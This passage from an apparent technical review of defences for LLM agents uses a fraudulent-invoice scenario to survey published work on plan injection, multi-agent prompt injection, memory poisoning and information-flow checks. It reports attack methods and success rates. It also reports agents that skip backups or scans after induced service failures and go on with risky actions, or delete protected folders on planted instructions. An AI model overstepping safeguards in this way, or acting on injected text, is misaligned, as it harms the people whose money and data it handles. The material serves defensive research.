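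A subtler fraudster leaves the order of actions alone and tries to make the agent follow the branch for matching accounts when the accounts differ. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Outside data selects a branch that the plan already contains, which is not a violation under their definition. Whether the attack works here depends on what compares the accounts. If ordinary code compares the two account numbers, no text in the invoice can make different numbers equal. If a model reads both documents and reports whether the numbers match, a sentence in the invoice may sway its answer, and the agent would then ask the manager to approve a payment to the wrong account while still following the graph. Conditions that protect money should therefore be checked by code wherever code can evaluate them.

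An allowed sequence of calls can still carry a fraudulent account number. The 2005 rule had the same gap. Abadi and colleagues found that it would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which used a badly parsed web address to make a program launch a command shell. Their graph alone also could not ensure that a function with several possible callers returned to the one that had last called it, so they needed a separate protected record of calls. An agent that works through ten invoices at once needs a similar record to match each approval to its payment.

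### When the plan itself is open to editing

Agent-E, the web agent whose planner rereads its list of subtasks after every step, falls short of the rule because its host program keeps no protected copy of the plan to check steps against. The plan is text in the planner's input, and a model judges whether the next step is in order.

This explains the result mentioned earlier, in which defences that stopped hostile web pages did not stop changes to stored context. Patlan and colleagues' attacker could add text to that context but could not change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. In 45 browsing tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. With the defences on, a single insertion into Agent-E's first plan achieved this in 46% of attempts. Browser-use, an agent without a separate plan, sent the data in up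 to 63% of attempts when the researchers added text to its memory.

Attacks succeeded more often when the added text fitted the task. On Browser-use, unrelated instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts, compared with 63% for instructions that linked the user's task to the attacker's goal through a plausible intermediate step. In a separate test on Agent-E, unrelated instructions to send private data never succeeded, while connected ones succeeded 53.3% of the time. The planner's review therefore gives some protection against crude edits but much less against careful ones. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and the researchers' first experiments suggested that stronger reasoning models resist better.

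The threefold advantage of plan injections over prompt attacks mentioned earlier comes from the full paper's abstract. In the workshop abstract, Patlan and colleagues instead use the factor to compare instructions that fit the task with instructions that don't, which is closer to the 63% and 19% measured on Browser-use. Without defences, plan injections had no threefold advantage, since both they and prompt attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

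The remedy is to keep the plan outside the model's input, where only the host program can change it, and to compare every proposed call with that copy. If the plan must be stored on a disk that others can access, a message authentication code will reveal edits, as long as the host program that holds the key has not been compromised.

### Planning from the request alone

A protected store doesn't help if hostile text has already shaped the plan. One simple response is to filter the text. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) ranks system text highest in a model's input, followed by developer text, user text and retrieved documents. A gateway in front of the model searches the lower-ranking parts for fake role labels and phrases meant to override instructions, then passes, cleans or blocks the request.

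Despite its name, this design doesn't limit tool calls or their order. Alam and colleagues describe control-flow integrity as an inspiration, not a direct transfer. The gateway adds a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. It caught all 100 attacks in a test set and stopped none of the 50 harmless requests. However, the researchers wrote the test set themselves, and the sample attack they print contains the kind of override phrase the filter looks for. Forged reasoning doesn't need such a phrase, so it would probably get through.

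CaMeL, a design from 2025, instead keeps outside text away from the model that plans. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the process has four parts:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that carries out the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the planning model never sees.
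3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, such as the total on an invoice, it passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before a tool call, it can check this record against a security policy.

For the request "pay Hallam's invoice", the text of the invoice can affect the payment amount, but it can't add a step that sends an email. The planning model writes code without access to the results that the code will handle, so the tool descriptions must state the exact format of every result. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to their test environments before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

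CaMeL protects the plan but doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. The user's request didn't mention the manager, and if the planning model leaves out the manager's approval, the interpreter will run the program without it. To ensure that approval is always required, a company would need a rule that applies to every plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extension called CaMeLoT that checks plans for temporal properties, which could include a requirement that approval come before payment.

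### Plans that cross from one agent to another

The protection can also fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the hostile instruction in that message and added the email to its program.

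The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents has some request that opens the same gap if one of the tools returns untrusted data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any call whose instructions depend on a tool result. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted attacks. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so this test can't measure any benefit for that model. The researchers point out that stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded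 against every frontier model tested.

### Plans that need yesterday's results

Planning is harder when an agent remembers things between requests. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday the user writes, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The planning model has to be told that a stored invoice exists, but if it reads the invoice, it also reads the fraudster's text.

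SPA stores each result as a value, a label that records how trusted and how confidential the value is, and a description of what it represents. The planning model writes the description before the tool runs, and when it plans later, it sees only these descriptions. The interpreter fetches the value and restores its label while carrying out the plan.

The plan may contain six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having an isolated model read some text, showing something to the user, branching, and looping. SPA permits no free-form code, so a checker can trace every dependency before anything runs. The planning model gets one attempt per request, so if the plan breaks a rule or a tool fails, SPA reports a failure instead of asking for a revised plan. If retries were allowed, error messages could carry outside text back to the planning model or help it adjust an unsafe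 plan until the checker accepts it.

SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, because a hostile plugin could put misleading text in them. The model then plans with imaginary tools, which the host program later matches to real ones. In the tests, about three quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, so this option is not yet practical.

Hiding stored values reduced task completion much less. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time. Showing the values to the planning model raised the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 65.9% and the share of successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.6%. The small rise in attacks is weak evidence that stored text is harmless to a planner because, as *SPA* notes, the benchmark's attacks target the current request and rarely exploit what is read during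 a later one.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to all of these designs is that, for many requests, the right actions depend on what the agent finds. "Deal with this week's letters from suppliers" could involve a disputed bill, a new address, or a question for the warehouse, and a planning model can't list the right tool calls for letters it hasn't read.

Experiments confirm that agents complete fewer tasks when their actions are fixed in advance. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a fixed plan for each AgentDojo task, along with limits on the arguments of each tool call. The share of completed tasks fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. Agents with fixed plans did about as well as those with flexible plans when a task needed one or two calls, but much worse when it needed three or more. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a harder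 benchmark of open-ended tasks that Li also helped to create.

DRIFT addresses this by letting the plan change under supervision. When the agent proposes a call outside the plan, a model first classifies the tool as one that reads, writes, or acts on third parties, for example by sending email. DRIFT always permits reading. For the other two classes, a validating model judges whether the call fits the user's original request. DRIFT adds the call to the plan if it fits and asks the user if it doesn't. Another model checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and the host program removes them before storing the result.

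For the invoice agent, an unplanned look at the purchase order would go through at once. An unplanned email to an unknown address would go to the validating model and then, one hopes, to the user. The table shows how DRIFT and SPA performed on AgentDojo:

| Protection | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| DRIFT, fixed plan only | GPT-4o-mini | 43.2% | 2.1% |
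| DRIFT, plan with supervised changes | GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| DRIFT, complete | GPT-4o-mini | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| SPA, fixed plan only | GPT-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| SPA, fixed plan and checks on where values came from | GPT-5.4-nano | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The two studies used different models and attacks, so their rows can't be compared with each other. *SPA* also didn't test an unprotected agent, so it's unclear how many of its attacks would have failed anyway. In DRIFT, allowing supervised changes to the fixed plan recovered about three quarters of the tasks that the plan had lost, but more than doubled the number of successful attacks. Removing instructions as well brought that number down again. In SPA, four attacks, all on banking tasks, succeeded in 949 runs without the checks on values. The checks prevented all four but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. DRIFT's tests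 treated every question to the user as a refusal. A real user could allow some of those tasks to be completed, or approve something harmful.

The drawback of DRIFT's flexibility is that a model again decides whether a risky call may proceed. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* demonstrates attacks that get past similar checks, in which a model judges whether an action serves the original goal, even when that model is advanced. The paper instead proposes ControlValve, which returns to the principles of control-flow integrity. DRIFT's practice of letting read calls proceed freely also calls for some caution, because each additional document could bring hostile text into the agent's history.

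Another reply to the objection is that better models write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found some support for this on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it for those two by less than one further point. A loss of 13 points is still large, and even a skilled planner can't use a fact that appears only in data it hasn't read.

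The objection is therefore strong for open-ended work but weak for routine payments. Li and colleagues measure complexity by the number of calls, but the invoice agent takes the same five steps every month, so a developer can write them down. It is probably best to have an agent with a fixed graph make the payments and a more flexible agent, without access to the payment tool, answer the letters.

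### When a planned step fails

Even a routine task can depart from its plan. Suppose the supplier register is down when Hallam's invoice arrives. An agent free to change its steps might take the account number from last month's note, or from the invoice itself, and make the payment. The user would get what they asked for and might never learn that the agent hadn't checked the register.

Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave seven models twelve kinds of task in which a protective step had to come before a risky one, such as a backup before an edit or a scan before an upload. In some runs they made the protective service fail temporarily. An outsider could cause such a failure without interacting with the agent, for example by using up a request quota that several applications share. Such an attack would involve no hostile text, so nothing in the agent's input would look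 suspicious.

When the researchers aimed failures at the protective step, the agents went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when failures occurred at random points. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agents still finished the task, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted them as successes. The agents also ignored protective steps and carried out the risky action in 84 of 251 runs without any failure.

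The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini went ahead unprotected from the outset in 25 of 36. Some models did worse after repeated failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs after at most one failure and in 20 of 36 when the service could fail up to three times. In 68 runs of a follow-up experiment, agents carried on even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

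A fixed graph would prevent this, because it has no transition from a failed lookup to a payment, but it would also leave the invoice unpaid until the register was working again. ARGUS, which Ma and colleagues propose, attaches conditions to the risky action and lets the agent choose the steps that lead to it. An upload, for example, requires a successful scan of that exact file and a valid permission for that destination. The agent may use another scanner if the usual one is down, but a scan no longer counts if someone edits the file afterward. The agent can also submit an alternative plan, which ARGUS tries out on a copy of the current state. The host program checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

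In 864 further runs with four models, the researchers observed 97 losses of protection, none of them in the 576 runs with ARGUS enforcement. They note that this is expected when every risky action has to pass a gate, and that a tool that bypasses the gate would get no protection. Blocking unsafe actions without explanation left much of the work undone. During failures, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks this way, but 21 of 33 when the host program also explained what was missing and how to obtain it. For DeepSeek Flash, the explanations raised the number from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Most of the gain came from the explanations, since the agents rarely used the option to have a whole plan checked in advance.

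Ma and colleagues also tested payments, using scripted steps instead of a model's decisions. Each approval covered the exact details of one payment, so when a fee changed from 20 to 21, the host program required a new approval even though the higher fee was within the permitted limit. They then tested what happens if permission lapses between the plan and the action, for example because someone revokes it or the company changes its policy. Across the four kinds of task, a version that relied on the permission it had checked at the start let through all 112 outdated operations, while a version that checked again at the moment of execution rejected them all. The invoice agent faces the same risk whenever it resumes from a checkpoint after waiting two days for the manager.

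## Checking where the values in each action came from

Suppose the fraudster's invoice shows Hallam's real account number at the top and a different one in the footer, marked as the account for this month's payments. Ordinary code compares the number at the top with the supplier register and finds a match. The manager approves. The model then copies the footer number into the payment call. The calls come in the planned order, so the graph of allowed calls doesn't stop the payment.

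### Attacks that change only data

Security researchers found this gap in 2005, the year control-flow integrity appeared. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) describes attacks on widely used server programs with known memory bugs. These attacks overwrote only ordinary data, whereas the usual attack overwrote an address so that the processor jumped to the attacker's code.

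One target was a file server that takes on administrator rights for a single operation, then reads a stored user number and drops back to that user's rights. The researchers changed the stored number from an ordinary user's to 0, the administrator's. The program followed its normal path but kept full rights. The attacker could then download the system's password file, add an account and upload the file again.

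Chen and colleagues identified four kinds of data worth attacking: configuration, user input, user identity, and the results of decisions, such as whether a password was correct. In their input attack, the attacker passes a check with harmless input, then swaps in harmful input before the program uses it, which resembles the invoice with two account numbers.

These attacks took detailed knowledge of each program, and the researchers failed against one mail server because they did not know it well enough. Twenty years later, Chong (2025) found in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that defenders still had not adequately addressed the threat. Attacking an agent requires much less knowledge, since the fraudster only has to know that companies pay the account printed on an invoice.

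The agent version also needs no memory bug. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* describes attacks on ordinary programs as writing data to unintended locations, but a supplier is entitled to write the footer of its own invoice. Restricting who may write where therefore doesn't stop the attack, and the host program has to control what a value from an invoice may determine. In a similar case from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent sends the colleague the wrong amount, even though it uses the correct tool.

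### Integrity labels and controlled release

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along as the data moves. The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. A value made from several others is trusted only if all of them are:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The rule for actions is that untrusted data must not determine the value of a sensitive field. In a payment, the account number is sensitive, but the reference text usually isn't.

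Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this idea. They first show why a simple version blocks too much. A model reads its whole input at once, so after it has read the invoice, everything it writes has to count as untrusted. The host program would then refuse the payment even if the account were correct. *APPA* (2026) proves that an agent's session label can only stay the same or become more restrictive as the agent reads more.

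Like CaMeL, FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. Each value keeps its label, and the decision to call the tool remains trusted even if an argument is not. A policy can specify which arguments may be untrusted. For example, a message may contain web text, but its recipient must come from a trusted context.

When the planning model needs to learn something about the hidden text, FIDES can send the text to an isolated model whose answer must fit a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it conveys only one bit, so a policy may let the planning model act on it. Costa and colleagues reason that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. This limit is sensible for checking whether an email contains a meeting request, but ordinary code should still compare account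 numbers.

Payments need a narrower kind of controlled release, in which trusted code validates one value for one destination. The code might read the amount on an invoice, compare it with the purchase order, and approve it for use only in the payment's amount field, leaving the rest of the invoice untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. However, they had labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where hostile text could appear. The policies in these tests also did not check tool arguments. FIDES can enforce a rule about account numbers, but these results are little evidence of whether it would stop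 an attack that changes only the account in an otherwise correct payment.

The checks reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding values recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly and the policies had blocked little. OpenAI's o1 used the variables better. Many banking tasks failed by design because they ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule forbids. The same conflict explains most of the loss in *SPA*, where integrity and confidentiality checks lowered completion on tasks spanning several requests from 62.5% to 35.3%. Many legitimate tasks, such as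 paying an invoice, consist of acting on something an outsider wrote.

### Three kinds of authority for one payment

A correct account number isn't enough to authorize a payment, because the agent might pay twice or the payment tool might interpret a field unexpectedly. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking three things immediately before each action: the sensitive fields, the exact effect, and the act of making the call at all. The design, called CXI, ties all three to one standard description of the action, called the manifest.

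If W is anything an outsider could have written, X a sensitive field, and D a released value, the rule for fields is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Each release is valid for one field only. Unvalidated text may also pass through as opaque data, for example in a comment, but it gains no authority there. If another agent later reads the comment and acts on it, the text counts as W again.

Santos-Grueiro's examples come mostly from software repositories. Applied to Hallam's invoice, the six steps would run as follows:

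1. **Describe the action.** The host program converts the model's proposal into a manifest with the tool, account, amount, currency, date, approval and reference text. The manifest also identifies the version of the company's policy and of the records the check relies on.
2. **Check the fields.** Trusted code takes the order number from the invoice, finds the supplier on that purchase order, and releases the supplier's registered account for the account field. It releases the amount if it agrees with the order. The footer number has no release, so a proposal that contains it fails. The approval must come from the approval system, and the word "approved" in an invoice counts for nothing.
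3. **Check the exact effect.** Code that understands the bank's interface works out what the bank would do with this call, including any default settings. That effect must match one that a validator has authorised: a single transfer of €4,800 to Hallam.
4. **Find permission for the event.** The host program looks for a permission that covers this payment at this point in the task. It specifies the operation, the budget, the number of retries and an expiry time, so text in the invoice can't schedule a second payment.
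5. **Use up the permission.** A ledger marks the permission as spent and returns a lease, a one-time right to execute the manifest.
6. **Execute.** The payment tool runs only with that lease, and no other route to the bank may exist.

If anyone changes the account after step 2, the manifest's hash changes and the earlier authorisations no longer apply. If the agent crashes and proposes the payment again, the used permission can't authorise a second payment. But the ledger doesn't control what happens at the bank, so if the connection fails and the host program resends the request, only the bank can recognise the duplicate.

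Step 3 adds little to a simple transfer but matters more when another program interprets the agent's text. The same code patch can have different effects on two versions of a repository. CXI therefore authorises the resulting change to the files and rejects the patch if someone tries to apply it elsewhere.

### What the evaluation of CXI measured

Santos-Grueiro ran agents on 400 code repository tasks. They completed 231 (58%) safely, and he observed no unauthorised field, effect or event reaching a tool. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 ended because the host program couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because no authorisation covered the proposed effect. In the remaining 35, the agent carried out an authorised action that didn't accomplish the task.

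A company would have to weigh the 42% of tasks left unfinished against the result. The checks are most directly responsible for the 61 without an authorised effect, since a broader validator might have let some of them through. Parse failures may reflect the strict output format or the models' general ability. The total alone doesn't show how many tasks the same models would have finished without CXI.

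The AgentDojo results are less clear. Agents safely completed 199 of 720 episodes (28%) across six test conditions combined, so this is not the completion rate of the full design. With the exact-effect check, the host program admitted 204 actions, again with no observed escapes.

In one test, agents chose unauthorised field values, but the checks stopped all of these choices from leading to an unauthorised action. Open-weight models chose such values in 196 of 300 cases without a prompt explaining the policy, and in 67 of 300 with one. Closed models did so in 85 of 400 cases without the prompt and in none with it.

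Harmful actions can still occur with zero escapes, because the company's policy defines what counts as an escape. If the validator for amounts accepts €48,000 for an order of €4,800, the payment is authorised and the count stays at zero. Writing a sound policy is hard even for the designer. A first audit of Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 tools with 149 fields produced 18 findings, including missing limits on where a released value could go and approval by natural-language text. He corrected the policies before the final evaluation, but a company would have to write and audit its own.

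### The source of a value and the reason for choosing it

Suppose the fraudster is also a registered supplier, Marlow Paper. According to the invoice, Marlow now collects Hallam's payments, so the agent looks up Marlow and pays the account it finds. The account number comes from the company's own register. A system that tracks only where the number came from would label it as trusted, even though the fraudster's text determined which record the agent opened.

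CXI therefore tracks what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its characters came from. It also tracks what influenced the decision to act, including decisions to retry or to process payments in a batch. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also concludes from a range of defences that unsafe behaviour can result from influence even when the content is harmless.

A legitimate invoice also influences the choice, because the agent uses it to determine which supplier to pay. The release in step 2 limits this influence to selecting an order number, which trusted code then checks. If an invoice cites Hallam's order, the payment can go only to Hallam's account.

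In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one instruction to the next. A language model combines its whole input in every layer, and nothing in its output reliably identifies which sentence led to a particular word. The host program therefore has to assume that anything in the input may have influenced anything in the output. This is safe but overestimates the influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every value eventually carries every source's label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests estimating how much each source contributed, but how to do so remains an open problem, and an estimate would replace a definite guarantee with a probability.

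*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses such estimates to review an agent's actions afterwards. Its auditor, NeuroTaint, looks separately for copied content and for influence on the agent's decisions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. That makes it useful for investigating a suspicious payment, but a check that decides whether to release money shouldn't miss 6% of real flows.

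CXI instead keeps outside text away from the model while it writes a sensitive field. In the strictest version, the model generates the field from a fresh input that contains only trusted data and released values. A faster version leaves the invoice in the input but prevents the model from attending to its words. In a test with four open-weight models and 768 fields each, this blocked access to the raw untrusted text every time. The test doesn't cover the reasoning the model wrote after reading the invoice. That reasoning may repeat the fraudster's claim in the model's own words, so stricter settings block it too. With a closed model, the host program can't inspect attention and can only control what it sends in each call.

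Any system of this kind also has to keep the record of influence attached when the agent summarises or stores a value.

### PACT and PACE

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that assigns each argument of a tool call one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, such as an account or email address, and *content* is material such as the body of a message. The other roles cover commands, credentials, the selection of objects, and settings that change a tool's behaviour. PACT lets an outside source supply content but not a target or a command.

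PACT records a set of sources O and a trust level τ for every value. When an agent combines two values, the monitor keeps all the sources and the lower trust level:

(O₁, τ₁) + (O₂, τ₂) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂))

Only a certificate from a trusted procedure can raise a value's trust level, and each certificate is valid for specified roles. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking sources from one step to the next in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%. Untrusted text could then pass through an intermediate tool call and appear trusted.

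On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models and completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, compared with 28.9–30.9% for CaMeL. The attacks were not very demanding, since even without a defense, only one of 27 succeeded against each of two models and three of 27 against the third. These results therefore support the gain in completed tasks better than the gain in security.

PACT's monitor needs accurate roles and sources, which software has to infer in practice. On 20 real tools, the software identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. None of the six roles clearly fits the amount of a payment, which is neither a destination nor message content. PACT also doesn't cover harmful text in a permitted field, or a model that picks a dangerous tool and calls it with trusted values.

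CXI also checks the effect and the event. Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with an approximation of argument-level tracking on 20 attacks and 6 legitimate actions. The approximation stopped 12 attacks and CXI stopped all 20, while both allowed every legitimate action. He designed the cases to show what each part of CXI contributes and doesn't present them as a test of PACT itself. They do show that a payment can be an unauthorised repeat even when nothing is wrong with its arguments.

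*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines source tracking with a separate check on authority. Its host program keeps a graph of the data, tools and resources in a task. Before each call, the program looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and chooses where to cut it. It then compares the call's concrete effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Text written by the model can't widen those permissions.

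The formal guarantee requires the host program to preserve the cut and to check the final call again. The looser version used in the experiments lets the host program restore a call that the path check blocks if the authority check accepts it, and make certain repairs to a call without rechecking the result. A separate check for copies of secret data recognises common encodings but misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces.

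With gpt-5.6-luna on AgentDojo, this looser version cut the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%, while task completion fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. In another test, an attacker with a limited budget could adapt to the defence. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks without PACE and on none with it, though with only 30 tasks the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

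An experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B tested the two checks separately. On selected AgentDojo cases, each check alone stopped every attack, but the path check reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check reduced it only to 64.6%. On open-ended tasks from AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls. This was label explosion in practice, since nearly every call that could do harm was downstream of something suspect. PACE completed tasks there mainly because the authority check overrode those cuts, but it still finished only 33.3% of the selected tasks, compared with 66.7% for the unprotected agent.

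For routine payments, this is a reason to check the concrete effect against an independent source of authority rather than try to trace every influence. The user's request alone can't be that source, because a request like "Pay Hallam's invoice" contains neither an account number nor an amount. The company would have to supply both from its supplier register and purchase orders.

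## Signing memory entries

An agent that paid Hallam last month may take the account number from its notes instead of checking the supplier register, so a false note can redirect the money. If the host program attaches a tag or signature to every note, it can reject false notes that someone adds directly to the storage. Signing does much less against notes that an outsider tricks the agent into writing, because the host program signs those too.

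### How false entries reach memory

Someone with write access to the device or cloud service that holds an agent's memories can add entries directly. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) wrote false company policies into an agent's database, and the agent passed them on in 14 or 15 of 15 test scenarios. A filter that looked for suspicious wording still let 13 to 15 of them through.

Such rates depend heavily on what the planted entry says. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted a record ordering an agent to delete a protected folder. One wording succeeded in all 150 trials on each of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 50 other wordings on 29 models, the agents tried to delete the folder in 1.2% of trials on average, or 12.9% including attempts to delete a parent folder.

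An attacker without access to the storage can also get the agent to write to it. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for cryptocurrency agents, keeps all its users' conversations in one external database. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that imitated a past conversation in which the agent had agreed to send every transfer to one account. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end but stored the whole message. When someone on the social network X later asked the same agent for a transfer, it sent the money to the attacker's account. This was a single demonstration on a test network, so it gives no success rate. The researchers also describe writing directly to the database to plant instructions that could take effect only when a particular request arrives, but they did not test this attack.

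MINJA, an attack from 2025, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent to record a false association, such as that one patient's records now belong to another. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of the false entries reached memory and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. In the paper's own test with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty, but only 6.67% of the time when memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient concerned.

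However, filling a memory with genuine entries does not reliably prevent attacks. Sharma's agent already held 20 genuine entries, and an attack through ordinary queries still succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials. The difference may be partly due to how the agents searched their memories. The medical agent compared spelling, which favoured genuine entries that named only the right patient, while Sharma's agent compared meaning.

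The attacker doesn't need an account if the agent saves what it sees on web pages. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store a record of each browsing task and retrieve it for similar tasks. In the paper's example, a seller hides instructions in a product page that the agent visits while shopping. Days later the user asks for research on Reddit, and the agent posts a favourable review of the seller's product. Limiting the agent to one website per task would not prevent this, because the later task gives it permission to use Reddit.

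The attack, called eTAMP, succeeded in up to 32.5% of about 280 task pairs with GPT-5-mini and 23.4% with GPT-5.2. The researchers got these rates only when they also simulated faulty websites by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing the scroll direction and garbling typed text. They allowed the agents more steps in these runs, which also gave the hidden instructions more chances to take effect. Without the faults, the same attack succeeded in 3.6% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 6.4% with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 followed a different text, styled as an urgent system notice, in 22.3%. The researchers put the hostile text directly into the stored records, so the rates don't account for pages that an agent would never have saved or retrieved.

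Memory poisoning has also occurred outside research settings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 reports about Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, and a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender research team. Microsoft uses the term "AI recommendation poisoning" for planting memories to influence what an assistant later recommends.

### What the agent chooses to save

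Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found that 50.46% succeeded on average. Attacks succeeded more often on agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily. The researchers distinguish four occasions when an agent writes to memory: after an explicit instruction, under a standing policy in the system prompt, during compaction, and when turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

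A policy such as "save relevant information" can let in a false statement that contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it. During compaction, the model may take repetition as a sign of importance, so a fraudster who mentions Hallam's "new account" in several letters has a better chance of getting it into the summary. Procedures are riskier because the agent follows them directly in later tasks. Some agents also revise a procedure after each run and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, including any that an attacker added.

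The invoice company can reduce this risk by restricting what the agent may save. The agent could record that it paid an invoice and when, but look up the account number for each payment.

Checking each entry before storing it also helps, but mainly against simpler attacks. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in which false entries came from users, tools or other agents. Without a defence, the models behaved as the attacker intended in about 55–67% of cases. Checking entries before storage stopped many single false entries but was much less effective against two other kinds of attack. In one, the attacker splits a false claim into several plausible entries, such as "Hallam uses a collection agency" and "Hallam's collection agency is Marlow Paper". In the other, the entry is irrelevant until a certain situation arises, such as the month-end payment run.

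Checking an entry's text alone can't establish whether to trust it, since a false account number looks as plausible as a real one. Sharma proves a general version of this result for deterministic filters that use only an entry's content and the query. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text close enough in meaning to the query for the agent to retrieve it. To do better, the host program must also check where the entry came from.

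### What the tag has to cover

Sharma's design computes a message authentication code for each entry with a secret key K:

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

When the agent searches its memory, the host program recomputes each entry's tag and discards entries whose tags don't match. The check has to happen at retrieval because someone may have altered the storage since the entry was written.

This tag protects the three fields it covers, but an invoice agent needs more. *MemLineage* signs every field of the entry except the signature itself, including the author and hashes of the source data and of the model's input at the time of writing. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, also signs the identity of the company whose memory it is. Each omission would leave something for an attacker to change:

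| Field | What someone could do if the tag left it out |
|---|---|
| Content | Replace Hallam's account number |
| Author | Present a plugin's note as the finance manager's |
| Company | Copy a genuine note from another customer's memory |
| Session | Hide that the note came from a session in which the agent read a hostile document |
| Time | Make an outdated note look recent |
| Entry number | Put one genuine note in another's place |

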